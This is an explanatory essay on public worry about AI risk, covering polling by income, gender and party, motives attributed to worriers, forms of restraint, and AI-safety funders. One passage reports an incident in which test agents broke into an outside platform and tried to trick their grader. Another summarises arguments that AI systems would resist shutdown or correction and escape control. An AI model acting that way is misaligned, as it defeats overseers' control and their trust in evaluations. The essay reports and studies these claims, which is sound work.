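# Who worries about AI, whom the worry serves, and who pays for caution

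## The claims in dispute

AI-risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. People who hold this belief mostly want restraint, meaning any measure that slows AI development or attaches conditions to it. Some opponents dispute the danger. Others say that the people who worry are privileged, profit from the alarm, or fear the future. Some opponents make both arguments.

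In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years building large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that slowing the AI race might take agreements between rival companies or a temporary ban on some advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By the time Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) carried the story two days later, 100 million people had seen his posts.

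A conservative opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), responded to Coxon by claiming that he and his supporters had financial ties to Anthropic investors. According to the column, Coxon had accepted a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who led an early funding round for Anthropic. It also said that the first three accounts to spread his posts belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Whether or not those details are right, they concern Coxon and his supporters rather than AI systems, which were his subject.

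Others who called for a slowdown got similar answers that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told him and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", in a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Hong's *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026) takes its title from a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. On fear of the future, PJ Media's *America Hates AI, and That's Just Fine* (2026) says that any technology promising revolutionary change "is going to frighten people".

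Replies of this kind run five claims together:

1. Worry about AI varies with social position, so that some groups (the affluent, say) worry more than others.
2. Worry benefits those who voice it, in money, influence or standing.
3. Worry is a reaction to change as such, and would attach to any technology that altered life as much.
4. The costs of restraint fall on people other than those who worry.
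5. If any of these things is true, it tells us whether the danger is real.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting another. Suppose a survey found that retired doctors worry about AI far more than bus drivers do. Worry would then vary with social position, even though the doctors would gain nothing by voicing it.

Someone can also benefit from the alarm without disliking change. A firm that sells safety tests to AI companies earns more with each new testing rule, and its founders may be as keen on the technology as anybody. People who benefit may also be sincere. In 2023, a law professor wrote in Flux that he thought most signers of a public warning about extinction from AI were "genuinely concerned", and that he knew and respected many of them. He still argued that the warning would help industry insiders.

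People can dislike change without harming anyone else. If a village turns away every new machine, including AI, its own residents go without them. People may also resist AI for reasons other than its novelty. Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026) describes today's "AI Luddites", who want controls on AI to protect creative work and the dignity of labor, as "not so much anti-tech as pro-human".

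The claim about whom caution harms could be true even if people of every class and occupation were equally worried about AI. If slower AI development delayed a cancer drug by two years, cancer patients would suffer, whoever had asked for the slowdown and why. In PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), the writer Alex Epstein gives the everyday examples of teachers who could hand their grading to AI and nurses who could hand over their forms. He says people "have no idea what they're thinking about foregoing".

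Not every critic of the people who warn about AI goes on to dismiss the danger. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, who directs that digital-rights group, says "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" and then says that the technology is dangerous. Sacks questions the companies' motives but leaves the danger open, since, as he tells them, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Huang questions motives and also denies the danger. If he has separate grounds for the denial, his remark about motives adds nothing to it. Someone could also accept that a speaker's interests are evidence about what the speaker says, and then find that a particular speaker has no such interests.

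### What the worry is about

The dispute is mainly about the systems of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical review by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), describes two ways such systems might cause human extinction.

One disputed claim is that AI could cause harm through accident or misuse. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen puts expert knowledge within reach of small groups or even individuals. The review describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system built to find medicines. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

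The other route, which gets more attention in the literature, needs no malicious user. Proponents argue that it is difficult to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that this included his food. An AI system might likewise pursue the goal its makers specified, or something near it, and miss what they meant. Proponents also argue that, whatever its final goal, a system will probably do better at it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping that goal unchanged, so it would have reason to resist when its makers tried to shut it down or correct it. They add that AI may come to do much of the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement), and that its abilities could outrun those of the people trying to correct it.

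Critics reject different steps in this argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system, one that surpasses human thinking, would be indifferent to human values. In 2023, the law professor in Flux saw "no obvious path" from the models of the day to one that could defeat every attempt to contain it. People who worry about AI can now point to a small-scale case from July 2026. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, OpenAI was testing a model on hacking tasks when its AI agents, working together, broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing models, and then tried to trick the program that graded them. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack such targets.

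In the worst version of this, people would lose the ability to steer what happens to them. This loss is called disempowerment. It may come suddenly, when a system escapes control, or gradually, as people hand over infrastructure, defense and markets to machines and find that they cannot take them back. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve the term for extinction, because most of the public argument is about that. The wider sense, which they trace to the philosopher Toby Ord, also includes a dystopia from which humanity could not recover, so it covers permanent disempowerment even if everyone survives.

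Some people who put little weight on rogue machines worry about concentration of power. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from those who control a technology and use it to gather wealth and power. They fear what AI would do for "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". They also give priority to harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, lost work and fraud. A standard example is the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants.

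### What restraint can mean

The mildest forms of restraint are disclosure rules, which require a developer to publish an assessment of a model's risks or to report serious incidents. Testing and audits by outsiders go further, and an audit works much like a license if the auditor, or the government behind it, can block a release. Evaluators may also work inside the company with an employee's access. Limits on speed, such as restrictions on how far AI may take over building its successors, are stricter still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation ranging from disclosure rules to limits on speed, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Coxon's temporary ban on some advances goes further than Amodei supports. The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and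 Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026 (date from Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*).

Measures also differ in who imposes them. A company can restrain itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between what a system does and what people want from it). Rival companies can agree on a pace, though antitrust law may be an obstacle. Governments can legislate or negotiate with one another. A refusal to use AI, by contrast, does not limit what developers can train. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, has promised that the company will not support AI-generated stories or art, but his promise binds only DC.

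The claims that restraint enriches Anthropic and that it hurts the poor are hard to assess without knowing which kind of restraint the speaker means. A disclosure rule and a ban would have very different effects on Anthropic's sales and on a patient waiting for a drug.

### The dispute since 2016

On June 26, 2016, the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an essay by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. Crawford (2016) called the alarm about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination already being built into software. In a passage that Boing Boing excerpted, she wrote that the loudest voices on the subject were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator". For people who faced bias, she wrote, the threats were already present.

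The argument reached a much larger public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to make this easier. The signers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign. The release also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

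Critics attacked the executives on the list. Lazar and colleagues wrote the same day that the rules these signers had proposed would "further cement their power", and that anyone who really thought current systems might kill everybody should shut down the data centers. The professor in Flux added that a distant threat is easier for a company to discuss than the harm its products do now, and that "Doomsaying is great marketing". Two years later, Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that many of the signers were academics, politicians and others without an executive's stake.

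By October 2025 the charge had reached the White House. Sacks, then its AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In January 2026 Huang asked what people who take end-of-the-world scenarios to governments hope to gain, though he conceded that they say many sensible things. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* noted that Nvidia itself gains a good deal from enthusiasm about AI.

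In September 2026, heads of frontier developers themselves asked for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei within days, according to Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*, while Amazon declined to support an industry-wide slowdown. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records that Trump refused and that China's leadership spoke of a "Cold War playbook". He also found that some readers of Amodei's essay thought it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering, while others thought it was far too weak. In October, The American Conservative conceded that Amodei might have "some benevolent intentions" but still asked who would benefit. Amodei published his outline for legislation in November, and Hot Air replied on December 1 by describing Anthropic's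 investors, its founders' marriages and its ties to the groups that would do the evaluating.

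## Which members of the public worry about AI

Surveys of the general public can test whether worry about AI varies with social position. Crawford wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, but she was describing people with a platform. If the same pattern held among the general public, worry would rise with income, and white men would worry most. Comparisons between countries give this pattern some support, but surveys within countries mostly contradict it. Most pollsters ask about jobs and daily life rather than catastrophe, and a person can fear losing her job to AI without believing that it endangers humanity.

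### Rich countries and poorer ones

The American polling organization Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May 2026, and ran two more surveys in the United States. It compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, using the World Bank's classification. Each group's figure is the median across its countries.

| Share of adults who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
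|---|---|---|
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

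The gap is 19 points on jobs, 13 on inequality and 9 on general concern. Pew also reports that concern and excitement follow gross domestic product (GDP) per person much less closely than expectations about jobs or inequality do. People in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, among the poorest countries in the comparison, are less likely to expect job losses than Australians or Americans, though Singapore, a rich country, is an exception. 46% of Americans expect AI to increase inequality, compared with 13% of Colombians.

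Some of this difference could reflect how much people have heard about AI. A third of adults in the typical middle-income country were not sure what AI would do to jobs, and people who have never heard of AI can hardly predict its effects. But uncertainty alone explains little of the difference. Treated as single countries' results, the medians imply that among people who were sure, about 71% in rich countries and 55% in middle-income countries expect fewer jobs, still a gap of 16 points. Awareness may matter indirectly, since people who have heard a lot about AI have probably also heard predictions of mass unemployment. Rich countries may also have more office work for AI to take over.

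### From countries to people

Group comparisons don't show that rich people worry more than poor people. Inferring how individuals compare from how their groups compare is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, yet foreign-born people were less literate than the native-born. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where native-born literacy was high.

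The same can happen with worry about AI. Suppose that in a poor country one adult in five is a graduate, and that 30% of graduates and 40% of other adults worry. Overall, 38% worry. Suppose that in a rich country half the adults are graduates, and that 50% of graduates and 60% of other adults worry. Overall, 55% worry. Worry is more common in the country with more graduates, although graduates in both countries worry less than other adults there.

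Rich countries also have more schooling, so comparing countries can't easily separate the effects of income and education. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen separated the two among Americans in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), using a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults. The sample came from a commercial panel and matched the census on several traits, but it was not random. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much eight possible developments worried them, including a robot recommending their cancer treatment and faked recordings circulating before an election. They also said how much they supported further development of AI.

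People with more education were more supportive of AI. Each step up in schooling went with 0.08 of a point more support on the seven-point scale, but no clear difference in concern. Each step up in income went with 0.04 of a point more concern and no clear difference in support. Whether better-off people are friendlier to AI therefore depends on whether "better-off" means more schooling or more money, and on whether the question is about worry or policy. Both effects are small. Ten steps up the income scale would correspond to 0.4 of a point more concern, not much more than the 0.27-point difference between women and men, with women more concerned.

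Palm and colleagues also controlled for whether people had used a tool such as ChatGPT, how much they trusted science and how cautious they were about new technology. The coefficients therefore reflect differences among people with the same habits and views. Because income and schooling may affect all three, the unadjusted difference between rich and poor Americans could be larger, smaller or reversed.

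In Latin America, people with less education are more likely to fear that AI or robots will take jobs, which is the opposite of the pattern Pew found among countries. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analyzed the answers of 48,403 people in 16 countries, collected in four rounds between 2017 and 2023. Overall, 63% agreed or strongly agreed with this fear. Education was the most consistent predictor across countries and years, though in Colombia political ideology mattered more.

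This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks, because the questions differed. Pew asked about the number of jobs in general. The Latin American pollsters asked about that only in 2017, when their question was whether AI and robots would eliminate more jobs than they created. In 2018 they asked about the respondent's job or a relative's, and in 2020 and 2023 about the respondent's own job within ten years. A surgeon could expect AI to shrink employment in her country and still think her own job is safe. The associations are also weak. When Cremaschi and colleagues sorted respondents into four types by their circumstances and political attitudes, the share who strongly agreed in 2023 ranged only from 15% to 17%.

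### Who worries inside a country

Gender is the trait most consistently linked to worry about AI in the American studies. Palm and colleagues found that women were more concerned than men, less supportive of further development, and less likely to think that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that its effects would be good. No other background trait was related to all four answers. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, asked about 16 concerns and tested a long list of traits, including age, education, household income, social class and politics. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted more concern. In Latin America, by contrast, gender made little difference after 2017.

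Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, think women's greater concern about AI is often a reasonable response to harms such as privacy violations and misinformation, rather than a sign of unfamiliarity or timidity. In the surveys they used, which covered 9,172 British adults in 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among younger people who were comfortable with digital tools and highly concerned about society, a difference that a lack of skill can't easily explain.

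Palm and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools worried less, but it is unclear whether using the tools reassures people or worried people avoid them. Work may also play a part. Stephany and Duszynski cite research showing that women hold a disproportionate share of the clerical and other cognitive jobs most exposed to AI.

Evidence on income is mixed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. A year later, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters found unfavorable views of AI especially common among women without a college degree, at 60%. These results count against the idea that worry is a luxury, while Palm and colleagues' finding on income mildly supports it. The findings could all be right, since poorer people may worry more partly because they use AI less,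 and Palm and colleagues controlled for AI use when they compared incomes.

A larger study found a similarly small role for income. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 American adults from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling. It sorted respondents into four groups by their answers to nine questions, six of them about specific worries such as biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information and lost jobs. The largest group, 43% of respondents, was very concerned about most of these. Another 29% were extremely concerned about nearly everything, 17.5% were somewhat concerned, and 11% had mixed views and the least concern overall.

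People with higher incomes had slightly lower odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the large "very concerned" group. The odds fell by about 5% with each step up a nine-step income scale, or by roughly a third from the bottom to the top. Income made no clear difference to the odds of being extremely concerned, and education made no clear difference to the odds of being in any group. Together, the ten traits that Rafe and colleagues tested, which ranged from age and race to party and region, predicted poorly which group a person was in. On a scale where 0 means that the traits don't help at all and 1 means perfect prediction, the model scored 0.025.

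Worry about one's own livelihood seems to be widespread. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 53% of Americans feared AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, with similar shares across ages, education levels and both sexes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did find an age difference in views on jobs in general in March. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. In Rafe and colleagues' data, people over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in the most concerned group, but also less likely to be in the least concerned one.

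Occupation is the biggest gap in this evidence. Neither Palm and colleagues nor Rafe and colleagues included it in their models, so their results can't show whether doctors worry more than bus drivers, or whether people worry more when AI can do much of their work.

### The white male effect

Research on other dangers suggests that white men may worry less about AI than everyone else. In 1994, the psychologists James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men consistently gave lower ratings than white women and men and women of other races, whose ratings were similar to one another. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who thought the risks very low. These men were better educated, had higher incomes and were more politically conservative than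 other people. The researchers suggested that white men might see less danger in technology because they create, control and benefit from more of it.

Others have since disputed the explanation. In 2007, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among white men who favored hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. They argued that such men play down a danger when rules against it would threaten the activities that give them status. In Sweden, where men and women are more equal, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) found no significant gap between the sexes, though people with a foreign background saw more risk than natives. So a person's standing in their society may matter more than being white or male as such.

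Applied to AI, the effect predicts that well-off, conservative white men will be the least worried part of the public, which is nearly the reverse of what the charge of privilege suggests. This doesn't refute Crawford, since a group can worry less than others on average and still supply most of the people who write books and give speeches about the danger. But it means one can't infer the public's views from who the famous worriers are.

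The American evidence fits the part about men better than the part about race. In Rafe and colleagues' data, men had about twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the "very concerned" one. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being extremely concerned, which Rafe and colleagues link to the use of algorithms in policing and credit scoring. But Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds than white respondents of being in the least concerned group, and respondents in the "other" racial category had more than two and a half times the odds. Palm and colleagues found no difference between white people and others on any of their four measures.

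Neither study settles the matter, because both estimated the effects of race and gender separately, and the white male effect is about the two combined. To test it, researchers would have to check whether the gap between men and women is wider among white people than among others.

Rafe and colleagues found that people who were extremely concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse problems in their communities than less concerned people did. The differences were modest, but they fit the broader idea that people have a general attitude to risk that they apply to many dangers. The survey can't show whether the extremely concerned are too anxious or the rest too relaxed.

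### How party and age have changed

If worry depended on fixed social position, it should change slowly or change for everyone at once. In the United States it has done neither. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its breakdown by party, Pew Research Center (2026) counts independents with the party they lean toward. These are the shares who said they were more concerned than excited:

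| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Concern rose sharply in both parties between 2022 and 2023. Over the next three years it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, while the national figure began and ended at 52%. Concern changed most among liberal Democrats, rising from 45% to 63%, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party.

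Concern about AI has continued to rise among young adults too, Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

People's race and sex don't change in a few years, and their schooling and income rarely change enough to explain a 25-point rise among Democrats. Some of the shift could come from people changing parties, since a Republican who started to worry about AI might have become a Democrat. Changing parties probably explains only a small part of the shift, because the largest changes were among liberals and conservatives, who are less likely than moderates to do so.

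Someone who thinks social position explains worry could reply that people's positions have stayed the same while the threat to those positions has changed. Consistent with this, the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share slipped from 70% to 68%. If AI had begun to threaten the kinds of work that Democrats and young people do, we would expect their worry to grow. But that would make worry a response to AI's effects on people, whereas the critics attributed it to privilege.

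Politics seems to me a likelier explanation for much of the party shift, though these surveys can't prove it.

Pew notes that AI has become an issue in the midterm elections, and a Republican president has rejected calls for a slowdown. Partisans who know little about a subject often adopt their leaders' views on it.

Democrats and Republicans still agree on a good deal about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

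### Extinction and loss of control

Poll answers about extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in spring 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Both figures can be right, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire.

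In mid-September, just after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico and offered them several levels of risk to choose from. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The time period also matters. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 Americans and asked separately about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50.

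The 73% who are concerned about human survival may not all be worried about AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Few polls on these questions report results by income, but Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* does. In its survey of 1,004 registered voters from around the start of March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 59% in households with incomes below $50,000 and 58% among Hispanic voters. If fear of losing control were mainly a concern of the affluent, one would expect the opposite. But this is only one poll, and the difference is small. If a quarter of the sample lived in households with incomes below $50,000, the margin of error for that group would be about six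 points, close to the seven-point gap. No gender or education group appears on Fox's list of the most concerned voters.

Very conservative voters were the most concerned group in that poll, at 63%, and 58% of Republicans shared the concern. But in 2026 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2023 the two groups had been almost level, at 42% and 45%. The Fox and YouGov results may differ because the questions did, since someone can fear domination by machines without expecting to die, or because of the timing, or because Fox surveyed only registered voters. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought destruction almost certain, though Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk.

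Support for restraint is also too broad to come only from a small, privileged class. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue.

Many people who worry about AI do not treat it as a priority, however. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct but left it off their list. Someone who tells a pollster that extinction is likely may never give money to a campaign, write to a senator or change jobs over it. The people who do are a much smaller group, and their incomes, education and politics may differ considerably from the public's.

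## Who argues for restraint, and who funds them

The organized advocates for restraint are mainly researchers at nonprofits and universities, some employees of AI companies, and the donors who fund much of the nonprofit work. Since 2025, clergy, politicians and celebrities have joined them. The claim that worry about AI belongs to a privileged few should be most likely to hold for this group.

Many of the professionals call their field AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the name could cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased decisions. People in the field tend to reserve it for research on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and their critics mostly have this narrower field in mind.

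### How the field recruits and reasons

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four of the field's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes the people involved as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to the study of existential risk and to two movements, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Longtermists hold that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

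Ahmed and colleagues illustrate recruitment with an imaginary computer science student who is uneasy about the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models at a tech company and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the community has shaped her education, her choice of employer and her idea of which research matters. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture has fused moral convictions with factual claims, and that outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims. In *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, a later episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed described a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, largely out of fear that China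 will build human-level AI before the United States does.

Much of this would be true of other movements. Environmentalists and conservative lawyers also have student groups, mentors, favorite books and prizes. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with another community, but Ahmed and colleagues say they did not study the rival "AI ethics" community in depth.

There is better evidence that the field developed apart from ordinary academic life. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Someone who posts a weak argument to a forum of like-minded people may not get the criticism that a university economist would probably get from a referee who dislikes her school of thought. Bareis,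 Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature for unstated assumptions and objected that it starts from the worst possible outcome. They would rather start from how people and institutions use AI.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews that asked 17 experts for their own views rather than those they had absorbed from colleagues, found more disagreement within the field than an outsider might expect. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, held an essay contest on AI risk and gave both first prizes to skeptics. One winning team used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other winner argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly escape their makers' control.

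### The TESCREAL account

The best-known attack on the field's ancestry appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as Ahmed and colleagues' paper. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue starts from the complaint that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say about their own industry. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, make an acronym out of seven movements:

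- Transhumanists want technology to take people beyond their biological limits.
- Extropians were an optimistic branch of transhumanism, active mainly in the 1990s.
- Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to run away from ours at some point, and want that to go well.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, hope that human or artificial minds will spread through space.
- Rationalists, who gathered around the forum LessWrong, try to reason with fewer errors.
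- Effective altruists and longtermists supply the last three letters.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a picture of the future, and that they descend from eugenics. They trace the link to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon became president of the British Eugenics Society. They also argue that people who race to build human-level AI and people who warn about it belong to the same tradition. Both groups think such a machine could bring utopia or ruin, so both treat it as the most important thing in the world. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything.

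Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and donors from these circles helped finance several of the companies that now lead the field. These links explain why so many of the people who warn about AI know the people who build it.

The acronym is less convincing as a description of what people believe. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that it leaves out the movement's socialists and feminists and reads like a conspiracy theory. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that it lumps together people who want opposite things. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and a singularitarian who wants machines to replace us have a few acquaintances in common but few goals.

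The fear is also older than most of the seven movements. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come nearer as they grew more capable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the passage. Wiener reached that view without a theory of utopia. Even if the movements grew out of eugenics, that would not settle whether a particular AI system will obey its makers.

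### The main donors and their stakes

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Stephen McAleese added up the field's grants in 2023 and found that Open Philanthropy had by then given roughly a third of a billion dollars to AI safety, about an eighth of all its grants. The rest went mostly to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

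Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly to existential risk work. By his own accounting, his donations paid for $44 million in grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both own or have owned part of a frontier developer. The Townhall column that attacked Coxon credited Moskovitz with leading an early investment in Anthropic, but when Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several other investors. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. According to press reports in 2025, Moskovitz was moving much of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which would let him influence how the money is used but not personally profit from it.

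These holdings are a conflict of interest, and critics have used them to allege regulatory capture. An investor's incentives depend on the measure. For example, someone with a stake in Anthropic has little to fear from a disclosure rule that the company already follows, but a lot to lose from a ban on more powerful models. Tallinn signed a public letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A long pause would have cut the value of his own shares, but a short one might have helped Anthropic catch up, so his signature isn't clear evidence of selflessness.

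Not all the large donors made their money from AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that it valued at roughly $665 million. The institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organized the 2023 pause letter. Companies have begun to pay for advocacy too, and money from AI investments supports both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about twice what Tallinn's donations paid for in a year.

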